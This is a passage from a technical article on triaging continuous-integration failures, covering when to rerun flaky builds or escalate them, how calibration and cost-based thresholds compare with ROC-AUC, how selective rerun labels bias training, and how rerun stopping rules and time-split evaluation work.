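| Isotonic regression | 0.564 | 608.05 | 50.5 |

Beta calibration cut the cost by 19% and left PR-AUC at 0.591, because a strictly increasing adjustment doesn't change the ranking. Isotonic regression lowered PR-AUC because it creates ties, but its cost was only 1.15 units higher than that of sigmoid scaling. That difference equals the cost of rerunning one persistent failure.

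The methods rank differently by hours saved than by cost. The uncalibrated scores had the highest cost but the second-largest saving in hours. The cost table and the hours must therefore weigh the two kinds of mistake in different proportions, because otherwise a lower cost would always go with more hours saved.

Zhu and colleagues don't publish the formula for the hours, but the figures allow a rough reconstruction. Escalating a flaky failure instead of rerunning it adds 7.85 units of cost, while escalating a persistent one removes 1.15. The smallest differences in decisions that fit both columns are that the uncalibrated scores escalate 23 more flaky failures and 51 more persistent ones than sigmoid scaling does. Rerunning a flaky failure would then save about 0.84 hours and rerunning a persistent one would waste about 0.56, which implies a threshold of about 0.40. Of those 74 failures,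 31% were flaky, which is enough to justify a rerun at a threshold of 0.128 but not at 0.40.

The reconstruction assumes that every failure of the same kind takes the same time, so 0.40 is only approximate. The reconstruction suggests that the 8-to-1 costs account for a developer's interrupted attention, or something else that the hours leave out. A team that mainly wants to save hours should derive its threshold from hours and then compare the calibrated models at that threshold. The hours column doesn't provide that comparison because every method in it used a threshold of 0.128.

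### Where ranking measures help

If the system must rerun a fixed number of failures, only their order matters. Let K be the number of reruns, P the number of flaky failures and TP the number of flaky failures among the reruns. The system reruns K − TP persistent failures and escalates P − TP flaky ones, so with SCOUT's costs the total is

0.15·K + 1·(K − TP) + 8·(P − TP) = 1.15·K + 8·P − 9·TP.

K and P are the same for every model, so the model with the most flaky failures in its top K has the lowest cost. Flores and colleagues prove this for any pair of error costs. With exactly six reruns, the narrow model clears six flaky failures at a cost of 88.9, while the broad model clears about two at a cost of about 124. The narrow model is now the better choice, which matches the PR-AUC ranking.

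Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, point out that this kind of selection, known as screening, needs only a sorted list and a cut at the right place, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. Probabilities do matter if K is only a maximum, because the system then also has to stop at τ\*.

Ranking measures are also useful before anyone has agreed on the costs. Zhu and colleagues compared telemetry windows of 30, 60 and 120 seconds and found PR-AUCs of 0.180, 0.191 and 0.199. The model that used only descriptive facts about the run had a ROC-AUC of 0.515, close to random. A team can drop such a model before the costs are set, because calibration can't fix a poor ranking. If a model's ranking were random, the best calibrated rule for the 100 failures above would be to rerun everything, at a cost of 98.

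Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe ROC-AUC as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the scores. A high ROC-AUC with a high decision cost therefore suggests that recalibration is worth trying. But the area summarises all cutoffs together, and a team that knows its costs can learn more from the curve itself. The slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio of the failures it adds. Rerunning them is worthwhile if the slope is at least

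(1.15/7.85) × (83/17) = 0.715.

The broad model's curve has a slope of 2.63 for the high group and 0.26 for the low group, so the system should rerun only the high group. Calibrated scores lead to the same decision.

### Hand's objection to ROC-AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a deeper objection: when ROC-AUC is used to summarise the cost of decisions, it gives different weights to the errors of different models. To see why, define the error cost at threshold t as

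E(t) = t × (share of failures that are persistent and rerun) + (1 − t) × (share that are flaky and escalated).

This is the cost in excess of perfect triage, scaled so that the extra costs of the two wrong actions add up to 1. For a calibrated model with base rate π, Hand's result is

ROC-AUC = 1 − (average of E(t)) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average takes each failure's own score as the threshold t.

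The broad model gives 40 failures a score of 0.35 and 60 a score of 0.05. Its error cost is 0.1105 at the first threshold and 0.0415 at the second, for a weighted average of 0.0691. Dividing this average by 2 × 0.17 × 0.83 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.755, as before. The narrow model's average puts 94% of the weight on a threshold of 0.117 and 6% on 1. Comparing the two areas therefore means comparing average costs under two different sets of assumptions about how much each error costs. Each set comes from a model that was trained to predict flakiness and contains no information about what a mistake costs.

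Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the error cost over the same distribution of thresholds for every model. The distribution he recommended peaks at 0.5, and only about 12% of its weight lies between 0.068 and 0.230, the range of thresholds from doubling or halving SCOUT's c_fn. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revises the distribution, while *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's assumptions about it arbitrary.

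Others defended ROC-AUC by changing the assumption about how people set thresholds. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. Expected cost then falls linearly as ROC-AUC rises, with the same weights for every model. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) extended the argument to a "rate-driven" rule, where the share of cases classified as positive equals the relative cost of a false negative. They also note that Hand had objected to ROC-AUC only for optimally chosen thresholds, and that many readers wrongly thought he had shown it was useless.

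Their example compares two models on one dataset, averaging the expected cost over all cost ratios:

| | Naive Bayes model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Expected cost, threshold always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected cost, threshold set from the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost, rate-driven threshold | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases better but gives poor probabilities, so it performs better only under the rule that ignores the values of its scores. A team that compared the models' raw scores at a cost-based threshold would reject it, even though recalibration might give it the lower error cost.

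The defence is sound, but it doesn't fit the triage decision. For SCOUT, the rate-driven rule would rerun 87% of failures (7.85/9) no matter how many were flaky. On the 100 failures above, the broad model's cost under that rule would be about 89 units instead of 56. Hand's objection therefore still applies to a team that sets its threshold from its costs and can rerun as many failures as it likes.

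### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often compare prediction models by net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. For n failures, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × τ/(1 − τ),

where FP is the number of persistent failures rerun. The factor τ/(1 − τ) converts mistaken reruns into the same unit as correct ones. At SCOUT's threshold it is 0.146, so about seven mistaken reruns cancel one correct rerun.

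The broad model has a net benefit of 14 − 26 × 0.146, or 10.2 per 100 failures. Multiplying by 7.85, the saving from each correct rerun, gives 80 units, the difference between the model's cost of 56 and the cost of 136 for always escalating. At any given threshold, net benefit and decision cost always rank models in the same order.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The table gives three points for each rule, per 100 failures, with the calibrated scores unchanged:

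| Threshold | Broad model | Narrow model | Always rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.068 (c_fn doubled) | 12.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.128 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.230 (c_fn halved) | 6.2 | 6.0 | −7.8 |

The two models' curves cross at a threshold of about 0.235. A team that is sure its threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.235 can choose the broad model without estimating the error costs more precisely.

Decision curves can also show that a model with a respectable ROC-AUC is worse than no model. Flores and colleagues reproduced a simulation with one million cases, 20% of them positive, in which several models had the same ROC-AUC of 0.75. The well-calibrated model had a net benefit of 0.16 at a threshold of 5% and 0.12 at 10%. A model that severely underestimated the risk had net benefits of 0.09 and 0.04 at those thresholds. Treating everybody, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.50, did better than the underestimating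 model at both thresholds, with net benefits of 0.16 and 0.11.

### Averaging over uncertain costs

If two models' decision curves cross within the plausible range of thresholds, the curves don't determine which model to choose. One option is to average over thresholds using the Brier score. If the decision maker treats the scores as probabilities, the Brier score equals twice the average error cost E(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two when they state this result but include it in their proof.) Unlike ROC-AUC, the Brier score uses the same weights for every model and penalises poor calibration.

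Weighting all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does, can still be misleading. The three sets of scores for the two groups have Brier scores of 0.120 (0.35 and 0.05), 0.206 (0.70 and 0.30) and 0.145 (0.10 and 0.01). The lowest set has a better Brier score than the highest, but at SCOUT's threshold it costs 136 and the highest set costs 98. This is because most of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 0.230, where underestimating flakiness does less harm.

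Flores and colleagues therefore restrict the average to a range from a to b that the team considers plausible. They first clip each score, raising anything below a to a and lowering anything above b to b. With y equal to 1 for a flaky failure and 0 for a persistent one, the average error cost over the range is

[mean of (y − clipped s)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (2(b − a)).

The second mean removes the error that clipping would cause even with perfect scores. For thresholds between 0.10 and 0.16, the results per 100 failures are 6.0, 10.8 and 14.8, in the same order as the decision costs.

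The restriction changed the choice of model in their study of breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about the risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with recommendations ranging from 1.66% to 3%. A tree-based model that Flores and colleagues adapted to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But when the score covered only the disputed range, the same model did best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662.

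This kind of average holds c_fp + c_fn fixed while the threshold varies. If a team is mainly unsure about c_fn, it can instead compute the decision cost under several plausible cost tables and average the results.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort the common measures by two properties of the decision:

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of positives |
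|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | net benefit; accuracy if both errors cost the same | precision or recall in the top K |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss | ROC-AUC or PR-AUC |

Triage without a rerun quota belongs in the left-hand column, and SCOUT's decision cost does the same job as net benefit.

Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and identify those with binary classifiers. Most of the binary classification papers at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy (55.8% and 61.3%). At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported ROC-AUC and only 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used measures such as the Brier score. Flores and colleagues checked only a handful of papers by hand, but the differences are large enough to hold even if the model misread some papers.

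Flores and colleagues also argue that most of these papers concern separate decisions with uncertain thresholds, and that researchers therefore usually choose the wrong measure. Their evidence for this is weaker. A second language model classified the vast majority of the decisions as separate, but they left its classifications out of their summary because the task required more complex reasoning.

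### A procedure for choosing

1. Find out whether the system must rerun a fixed number of failures. If so, choose the model with the most flaky failures in its top K on failures not used for training, and skip the remaining steps. If the number varies, compare the models over the likely range.
2. Otherwise, calculate τ\* and the lowest and highest thresholds that the team's cost estimates allow.
3. Use ROC-AUC or PR-AUC to drop models that are close to random. Keep any model with a good order, even if its raw scores lead to expensive decisions.
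4. Calibrate each remaining model on failures it wasn't trained on, trying more than one method.
5. Compare the decision costs at τ\* on a further set of failures, the same for every model, and include the two constant policies. Look at the failures on which the models' actions differ, since only those affect the comparison.
6. Repeat the comparison across the plausible thresholds. If the best model changes, refine the cost estimates or average over the range.
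7. If the difference in cost amounts to only a few failures, choose the model that is easiest to run and explain.

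## What reruns reveal, and when to stop rerunning

The labels used in all the comparisons so far come from reruns, so they depend on the rerun budget. A failure that would pass on its fifth attempt counts as persistent under a budget of three. Zhu and colleagues point out that raising the budget can change a label from persistent to flaky, but never the reverse. A model trained on small-budget labels will therefore tend to underestimate the flakiness that a larger budget would reveal.

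### How much a larger budget finds

Of the 35,634 flaky builds that Ge and Zhang found on GitHub, 10,406 (29%) needed more than one rerun before their outcome changed, and some needed as many as 20. To get better labels for a detector, they wrote a tool that reran failed jobs up to ten times, and it found 83 flaky jobs that the developers' own reruns had missed. They then inspected 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns and judged four flaky. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

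Ge and Zhang also report that 99% of flaky jobs passed within five reruns. This figure covers only jobs that some rerun had already exposed as flaky, so it probably overstates the share of all flaky jobs that five reruns would catch.

If each rerun passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in n reruns is 1 − (1 − q)^n. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) applied this formula to tests from 22,352 projects, after running each test up to 400 times. For 59% of the flaky tests, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran, and these needed three reruns after a failure for a 95% chance of a pass. Another 13% were flaky for other reasons within the project, such as network calls or random numbers, and most of these needed only one rerun.

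However, reruns are not always independent. In the same study, 28% of the flaky tests failed because of the machines they ran on. Every run on one machine failed for a while, and then every run passed, so three immediate reruns on such a machine provide little more information than one.

### Failures that nobody reruns

A deployed rule creates a larger gap in the labels, because the system may never rerun the failures it escalates. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Labels that are available for only one of the possible decisions are called selective labels.

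The worst response is to record every escalated failure as persistent. The next model is then trained on data in which low-scoring failures are never labelled flaky, so it gives them even lower scores and escalates more of them. Leaving the unlabelled failures out of the training data avoids this, but some mistakes still become permanent.

Suppose 20% of the failures that follow a long queue are flaky, so the system should rerun them. The team re-estimates this share each month by rerunning 50 such failures. In about one month in ten, six or fewer of the reruns will pass by chance, giving an estimate of 12% or less. That is below SCOUT's threshold of 0.128, so the system starts escalating the whole group. Each of these failures then costs 0.65 units more than it should, and there are no new reruns to correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high instead, the system keeps rerunning the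 group, and the failed reruns bring the estimate down.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on selective labels can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow. In their example, all cases are positive, but 90% have an input of −1 and 10% have an input of 1. The model has one weight and no constant term, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. With all the labels, the best weight is zero, which scores everybody 0.5. But any positive weight puts only the smaller group above the cutoff. Retraining on that group alone pushes the weight to its maximum and gives the other 90%, who are also positive, the lowest possible score. The example is deliberately extreme, and a more flexible model could fit both groups if it had labels for both, but no model can learn about a group that never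 gets labels.

Zhu and colleagues found no later run for 89% of the failure episodes in their GitHub Actions data. As a check, they gave more weight to labelled episodes of a kind that was seldom rerun. Beta calibration still helped, with a cost of 541 units compared with 706 for the raw scores. But such weights can correct only for reasons for rerunning that appear in the data. If developers reran a job because they recognised its error message, the weights can't correct for that unless the data includes error messages.

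### Correcting for a small budget

SCOUT's correction estimates how likely a failure is to pass if the system keeps rerunning it. Zhu and colleagues start with a Beta distribution for q, the chance that one rerun passes. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate using two numbers, α and β, which act like counts of passes and failures already seen. Its mean is α/(α + β). They estimated α = 0.79 and β = 42.20 from past reruns, so a first rerun has a 1.8% chance of passing (0.79/42.99).

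Each failed rerun adds 1 to β. After R failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt also fails is

(β + R) / (α + β + R).

To find the chance that several more attempts all fail, we multiply these fractions, raising R by 1 each time. After three failed reruns, the chance that the next five also fail is

(45.20/45.99) × (46.20/46.99) × (47.20/47.99) × (48.20/48.99) × (49.20/49.99) = 0.920.

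The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore 0.080. When SCOUT trains on three-rerun records, it sets the target to 1 for a failure that passed on a rerun and to 0.080, instead of 0, for a failure that did not. Zhu and colleagues call this the posterior-soft target.

The same calculation gives the share of failures that each budget would label flaky:

| Rerun budget | Share labelled flaky |
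|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 8 | 12.8% |
| 20 (extrapolated) | 26% |

The figure for eight reruns is close to the benchmark's actual 12.6%. Stopping at three reruns would miss more than half of these failures. The share keeps rising after eight, so eight reruns give a more complete label than three, but not necessarily the true one.

Because the prior is the same for every failure, so is the 0.080. A failure that followed a jump in network delay gets the same allowance as one that followed nothing unusual. If p₃ is the correct probability of a pass within three reruns, a model that learned the corrected targets perfectly would give

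0.080 + 0.920 × p₃.

This raises the probabilities without changing their order, so comparing the result with 0.128 is the same as comparing p₃ with 0.052. A team with well-calibrated three-rerun probabilities could therefore make the same decisions by lowering its threshold to 0.052.

### Results of the correction

Zhu and colleagues trained on three-rerun records from the simulated benchmark and tested against the eight-rerun labels:

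| Training method | ECE | Share rerun | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rerun labels, uncorrected | 0.320 | 99% | 757.4 |
| Posterior-soft target | 0.027 | 49% | 591.7 |
| Discrete hazard | 0.039 | 44% | 551.5 |
| Pass rate from counts | 0.028 | 38% | 525.5 |
| Pass rate from counts, stopping at the first pass | 0.028 | 37% | 521.0 |
| Positive-unlabelled correction | 0.598 | 100% | 765.4 |

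The correction reduced the calibration error (ECE) from 0.320 to 0.027, but the small rerun budget can't have caused most of the original error. If a model's scores matched the three-rerun labels exactly, they would be too low by the share of failures that pass only on attempts four to eight. That share can't exceed the share of all failures that are flaky, so the ECE would be at most about 0.13. The uncorrected model also reran 99% of failures, so its scores were far too high, as State LR's raw scores were. The two models probably differed in some other way, such as whether training gave flaky failures extra weight. A fairer test would first calibrate the uncorrected model on three-rerun labels.

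Three alternatives had lower decision costs than SCOUT's correction. Two of them estimate the pass rate q for each failure from the number of passes in its first three reruns. Zhu and colleagues prefer their own method because many CI systems stop at the first pass and so don't have complete counts. But the version that simulated this early stopping had the lowest cost in the table. The discrete hazard model estimates the chance that each attempt passes if all the earlier ones failed, which is possible even when a system stops at the first pass.

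The positive-unlabelled method treats a failure that never passed on rerun as unlabelled instead of persistent, and raises the scores to allow for flaky failures that the reruns missed. Raising scores that were already too high would explain why the method reran everything.

On the real TiDB failures, Zhu and colleagues trained on three reruns and tested against five. The correction lowered the cost from 60.0 to 45.8, a saving of 14.2 units, which is less than the cost of two needless escalations. The hazard model had a cost of 52.0 despite being the best calibrated. They don't compare these figures with a constant policy. If they tested on a fifth of the 341 failures, with the usual 57% flaky, always rerunning would have had a cost of about 40 units, less than any of the three models.

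They also ran simulated stress tests, measuring calibration but not cost. When only some kinds of error got reruns, the corrected model's ECE stayed at or below 0.022, and extra weighting for the missing kinds made it slightly worse. When the results of successive reruns were correlated, ECE stayed below 0.02. It was highest, at 0.045 and 0.069, in two tests where later attempts could be more likely to pass than earlier ones, because the system had time to recover or an earlier run had filled a cache. The Beta calculation assumes that each failure's pass rate stays the same, so we would expect it to do worst in these two tests.

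### The label and the action don't match

The correction makes the scores better estimates of whether a failure would pass within eight reruns. But the cost table lists 0.15 units for one automatic rerun, and a system that reruns once needs the probability of passing on that single rerun. For an average failure in the benchmark, that probability is 1.8%, compared with 12.8% for passing within eight reruns.

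The next table gives the expected costs for such a failure. As in SCOUT's table, a needless investigation costs 8 units, and delay costs 1 unit if the reruns don't clear the failure.

| | Escalate at once | Rerun once, then escalate | Rerun up to eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rerun passes | none | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Average number of reruns | 0 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the reruns | 0 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
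| Cost of delay | 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Cost of needless investigations | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Total | 1.03 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

The single-decision formula gives rerunning a cost of 1.02 because it combines the 12.8% chance of a pass in eight attempts with the cost of only one attempt. This makes rerunning look as good as escalating, but either way of actually rerunning costs about twice as much.

A team can correct the mismatch in two ways. If the system really will try eight times, the costs should cover all eight attempts. Under the prior, a failure that passes within eight reruns needs 4.3 of them on average, which costs 0.64 units, while a persistent failure uses all eight and costs 1.20 units plus 1 for delay. Elkan's formula then gives a threshold of

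2.20 / (2.20 + 8 − 0.64) = 0.230.

If the system will retry only once, 0.128 is the right threshold, provided the score is the probability that this retry passes. Under SCOUT's prior, only about one failure in 500 has a pass rate of at least 0.128.

The pass rates in the benchmark are unusually low. In Ge and Zhang's data, 71% of flaky builds changed outcome on the first rerun. If that rate held for every kind of flaky failure, a single retry would be worthwhile when the probability of flakiness was at least 0.128/0.71, or 0.18. This is higher than SCOUT's threshold, but much closer to it. However, developers chose which of those builds to rerun, so a team should measure its own first-rerun pass rate.

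A small rerun budget also needs no correction if it matches the policy. If a system always stops after three reruns, a failure that would pass on the fifth still goes to a person. The label from three reruns describes that outcome correctly, unlike the label from eight.

### Deciding one attempt at a time

The system doesn't have to commit itself to eight reruns in advance. After each failed attempt, it can decide again whether to make another.

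Let q be the chance that the next attempt passes, given that all the earlier ones failed, and let d be the cost of the extra delay if it fails too. Another attempt costs c_auto plus an expected delay cost of (1 − q)·d, and with probability q it saves an investigation worth c_fn. So the system should try again if

q·c_fn ≥ c_auto + (1 − q)·d.

Solving for q gives

**rerun again if q ≥ (c_auto + d) / (c_fn + d).**

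This threshold has the same form as the cost-based one, but the delay from one attempt replaces c_fp, and the chance that the next attempt passes replaces the chance that the failure is flaky. With d = 1, the threshold is 0.128.

Take an invented group of failures with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, which pass much more readily than SCOUT's:

| Failed reruns so far | Chance the next passes | Expected saving | Expected cost | Action |
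|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.90 | rerun |
| 1 | 0.167 | 1.33 | 0.98 | rerun |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 1.03 | escalate |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 1.05 | escalate |

The system should make two attempts and then escalate. This limit depends heavily on the cost of delay. If each failed attempt added only 0.1 units of delay cost, the system should continue until 15 reruns had failed. At CQSE, a rerun costs about 1/24,000 as much as an investigation, so the cost of machine time would hardly ever be a reason to stop. A limit such as its five reruns therefore has to be justified by delay.

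At the other extreme, the first rerun of SCOUT's average failure would save an average of 0.018 × 8 ≈ 0.147 units even if delay cost nothing, slightly less than the rerun's own cost of 0.15.

The rule compares stopping now with making one more attempt. The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this a one-stage look-ahead rule. It is the best possible rule for a limited number of attempts if the problem is monotone, meaning that once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it would stay met whatever happened next.

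The proof works backwards from the last permitted attempt, where looking one step ahead is enough because only one step remains. Suppose the rule recommends stopping one attempt earlier. In a monotone problem, the last attempt wouldn't be worthwhile either, so the option of making it is no reason to continue. The same argument applies to each earlier attempt. Triage with a Beta prior and constant costs is monotone because the chance of a pass, α/(α + β + k) after k failures, falls with every failure.

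The chapter's example is proofreading. Each reading costs c₁ and each misprint left costs c₂, so the reader should stop when the number of misprints the next reading is expected to find is no more than c₁/c₂. If each reading finds a fixed share of the remaining misprints, this number falls with each reading and the rule is optimal.

### When waiting helps

Looking only one step ahead can fail if the chance of a pass rises over time. In the chapter's simplest example, the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. The one-stage rule compares only the first two rewards, so it stops at once and misses the 2.

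A restarting server creates the same problem. Suppose an immediate rerun is certain to fail, but the server will be back by the time it finishes, giving a second rerun a 60% chance of passing. Under the one-stage rule, we would escalate, because the first rerun saves nothing and costs 1.15 units. Two attempts would save 0.6 × 8 = 4.80 units on average and cost 0.15 + 1 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 1.70, for a gain of 3.10. Waiting for the server and then rerunning once would be better still, because it avoids the first 0.15.

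Ge and Zhang found failures like this in jobs that had made too many requests to an outside service and had to wait for their quota to recover. A rerun can clear the failure, but only after the wait. The stress tests with recovery time and a warm cache have the same pattern.

The remedy is to compare escalating now with rerunning after each of several possible waits, such as none, five minutes and half an hour. If rerunning after any of these waits has a lower expected cost than escalating, the system should continue. The chapter calls this a one-time look-ahead rule, and a team using it would find the payoff of 2 in the example above. To use the rule, the team needs to know how the chance of a pass depends on both the length of the wait and the number of attempts.

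New evidence can also make the problem non-monotone. A second failure with a different error message might make a temporary fault more likely, so that a third attempt becomes worthwhile even though the second was not. A team that uses the one-stage rule may therefore escalate too early. But it will not rerun too long if its probabilities and costs are right, because continuing is optimal whenever the rule calls for it.

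### Testing thresholds in medicine

A rerun is also like a medical test, because its result changes what should happen next. Five years after publishing their treatment threshold, Pauker and Kassirer extended it to cases where a doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

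The range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice can be wide. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for hospital patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For patients in a stable condition, the threshold for treatment if no test was available was about an 80% probability of tuberculosis. With a rapid test available, testing was the best choice from 8% to 97%.

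In triage, withholding treatment corresponds to escalating, and treating without a test corresponds to dismissing the failure as flaky without a rerun. Testing means rerunning the job, then accepting a pass or escalating a failure. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, writes out the expected cost of each strategy, including the cost of the test itself. Let p be the probability that the failure is flaky, s the chance that a flaky failure passes on one rerun, T the cost of the rerun and its delay, and C the harm from dismissing a real fault. A persistent failure never passes, so the costs are:

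- Escalate: p·c_fn
- Rerun first: p·(1 − s)·c_fn + T
- Dismiss: (1 − p)·C

Rerunning has a lower expected cost than escalating when p·s·c_fn is greater than T. Since p·s is the chance that the next rerun passes, this is the same stopping rule with the delay included in T. Rerunning has a lower expected cost than dismissing when p is below (C − T)/(C + (1 − s)·c_fn). With s = 0.7, T = 1, c_fn = 8 and an invented C of 100, rerunning is the best of the three actions when p is between 0.18 and 0.97. Few failures are likely enough to be flaky to justify dismissing them without a rerun, which is a good reason for a triage system to offer only rerunning and escalating.

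The thresholds here need to account for the cost of the test. The formulas in de Rooij and colleagues' review assume the test is free. If a test never gives a false positive, they set the lower threshold at zero, so the system would rerun every failure. De Rooij and colleagues note that the formulas can mislead when a test is costly or harmful.

Unlike a medical test, which only informs the doctor, a rerun that passes also lets the developer's change proceed, so it can be worth doing even when nobody needs to know the cause of the failure.

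### Collecting labels that fit the decision

The label should match what the system will do. If the system retries once, immediately, the label is whether that first rerun passed. If it decides again after each attempt, the team needs the probability that each attempt passes given that the earlier ones failed, which a discrete hazard model estimates.

Interpreting reruns and deciding when to stop both require a record of every attempt, including its result, start time, machine and software version. A single "flaky" flag omits the number of reruns, which the stopping rule depends on. The record should also distinguish "failed every rerun" from "never rerun", so that nobody later counts a missing flag as a persistent failure.

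VirtusLab's *Classifying Failures Before Retrying*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, explains why the machine and software version matter. A test might fail on a worker with one system image, then pass when rerun on a worker with an older image. The newer image may be broken, in which case the test would fail on it every time, even though the pass makes the failure look flaky. The rerun used a different image, so this case doesn't meet the definition of a flaky failure.

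The guide also warns that retry limits at different levels multiply. If the CI service, the build tool and the test runner each allow three attempts, one failing test can run 27 times. A team that logs only the outermost level would underestimate the cost of a rerun and the number of attempts behind each label. VirtusLab recommends retrying at only one level and keeping the evidence from the first failure even if a later attempt passes.

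To fill the gap the rule creates, the system can rerun a small random share of the failures it escalates. It should start these reruns immediately, in the background, so the person who receives the failure doesn't have to wait. If the system escalates 1,000 failures a month and reruns 5% of them once, the reruns cost 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 units, less than one needless investigation. Each result then counts 20 times in training, to stand for the failures that weren't chosen. These weights are exact because the team set the 5% itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues had to estimate their weights for the GitHub data.

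If 4% of fifty monthly reruns pass, the team sees only two passes a month, so it may need several months of results before it can correct a score. It can learn faster by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where a small error in the score is most likely to change the action. For example, it could rerun 20% of the failures that score between 0.05 and 0.128 and 2% of those that score lower, weighting the results by 5 and 50 respectively.

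A few of the sampled failures can also be rerun many more times. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) recommends few reruns for each code change, more at night and the most before a release. It also calculates that even 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000. For triage, nightly reruns are best kept as a separate measurement, because a job that passes at night on an idle machine might still have failed an immediate retry.

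A team that can't rerun any escalated failures can fall back on a method from Valdrighi and colleagues. It sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability for each unlabelled case, then trains the model to minimize a close upper bound on the worst loss those limits allow. In their lending simulation, this performed almost as well as training with every label. But the method depends on accurate limits, and a team that has never rerun an escalated failure has little basis for setting them.

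## Testing the rule and keeping it valid

A team can test the finished rule on past failures before letting it act on new ones. The steps go in this order:

1. Sort the labelled failures by date and cut them into three consecutive parts, such as the earliest 60%, the next 20% and the latest 20%.
2. Fit the model on the earliest part.
3. Fit the calibration method on the middle part.
4. Calculate τ\* from the cost table, and don't change it after seeing results.
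5. Run the rule on the latest part and add up its decision cost.
6. Work out what always rerunning and always escalating would have cost on the same failures, and put an interval around the rule's saving over each.

### Splitting by time

Suppose one network fault causes ten jobs to fail. A random split would put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The model would then get credit for recognising a fault it had already seen, even though the next fault in use will be new.

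*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measures how the split between training and test data affects the scores of models that predict how soon a line of code will be deleted. On a scale where 0.5 means random ordering and 1 means perfect ordering, a model scored 0.83 when the split kept lines from the same file together, about 0.75 when it kept lines from the same commit together, and 0.72 when the test lines came from a later period. Lines added in one commit tend to be deleted together, and a split by file can put them in both the training and test sets. The paper recommends testing forward in time from several cutoff dates and reporting the spread of scores, since any single test period may be unusual.

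Splitting the data by time does not prevent every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on detecting attacks on industrial control systems, lists measurement windows that overlap the boundary, inputs scaled with statistics from the whole dataset, and thresholds calibrated on the test data. SCOUT's telemetry window is 120 seconds long, so two failures a minute apart share half their measurements. A two-minute gap between the parts prevents that overlap, but a one-day gap is safer because one fault can cause failures for hours. The reruns used to label a training failure must also finish before the next part begins.

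Zhu and colleagues also tested State LR, their telemetry model, on other splits. Its PR-AUC was 0.241 when they held out whole tests and 0.239 when they held out whole commits, compared with 0.199 on the latest failures. Some of that gap may come from a smaller share of flaky failures among the latest ones, which lowers the PR-AUC of any ranking.

### An interval for the saving

The rule and always escalating differ only on the failures that the rule reruns. With SCOUT's costs, each flaky one saves 7.85 units and each persistent one loses 1.15. If D is the total saving over n failures, its standard error is approximately

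√(sum of the squared savings − D²/n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Separate intervals for the two costs would exaggerate the doubt. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, point out that such results are correlated, because a sample that happens to contain few positive cases affects both policies.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong, as the clusters of flaky tests in *Systemic Flakiness* show. If one fault accounts for ten of the correct reruns, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A team can allow for this by resampling whole days or incidents. To resample days, it draws them at random from the test period, with repeats, until it has as many as the period contained, and then recalculates the saving. It does this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the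 results as the interval.

An interval that includes zero is not a reason to reject the rule. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model, tested on 600 patients, for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit was equivalent to sparing 9 men in 100 a biopsy without missing more cancers, yet the interval for its gain over biopsying everyone just included zero. Reliably excluding zero would take four or five times as many patients. Doctors must still choose in the meantime, so Vickers and colleagues argue for choosing the option with the best expected result and using the interval to decide whether to collect more data.

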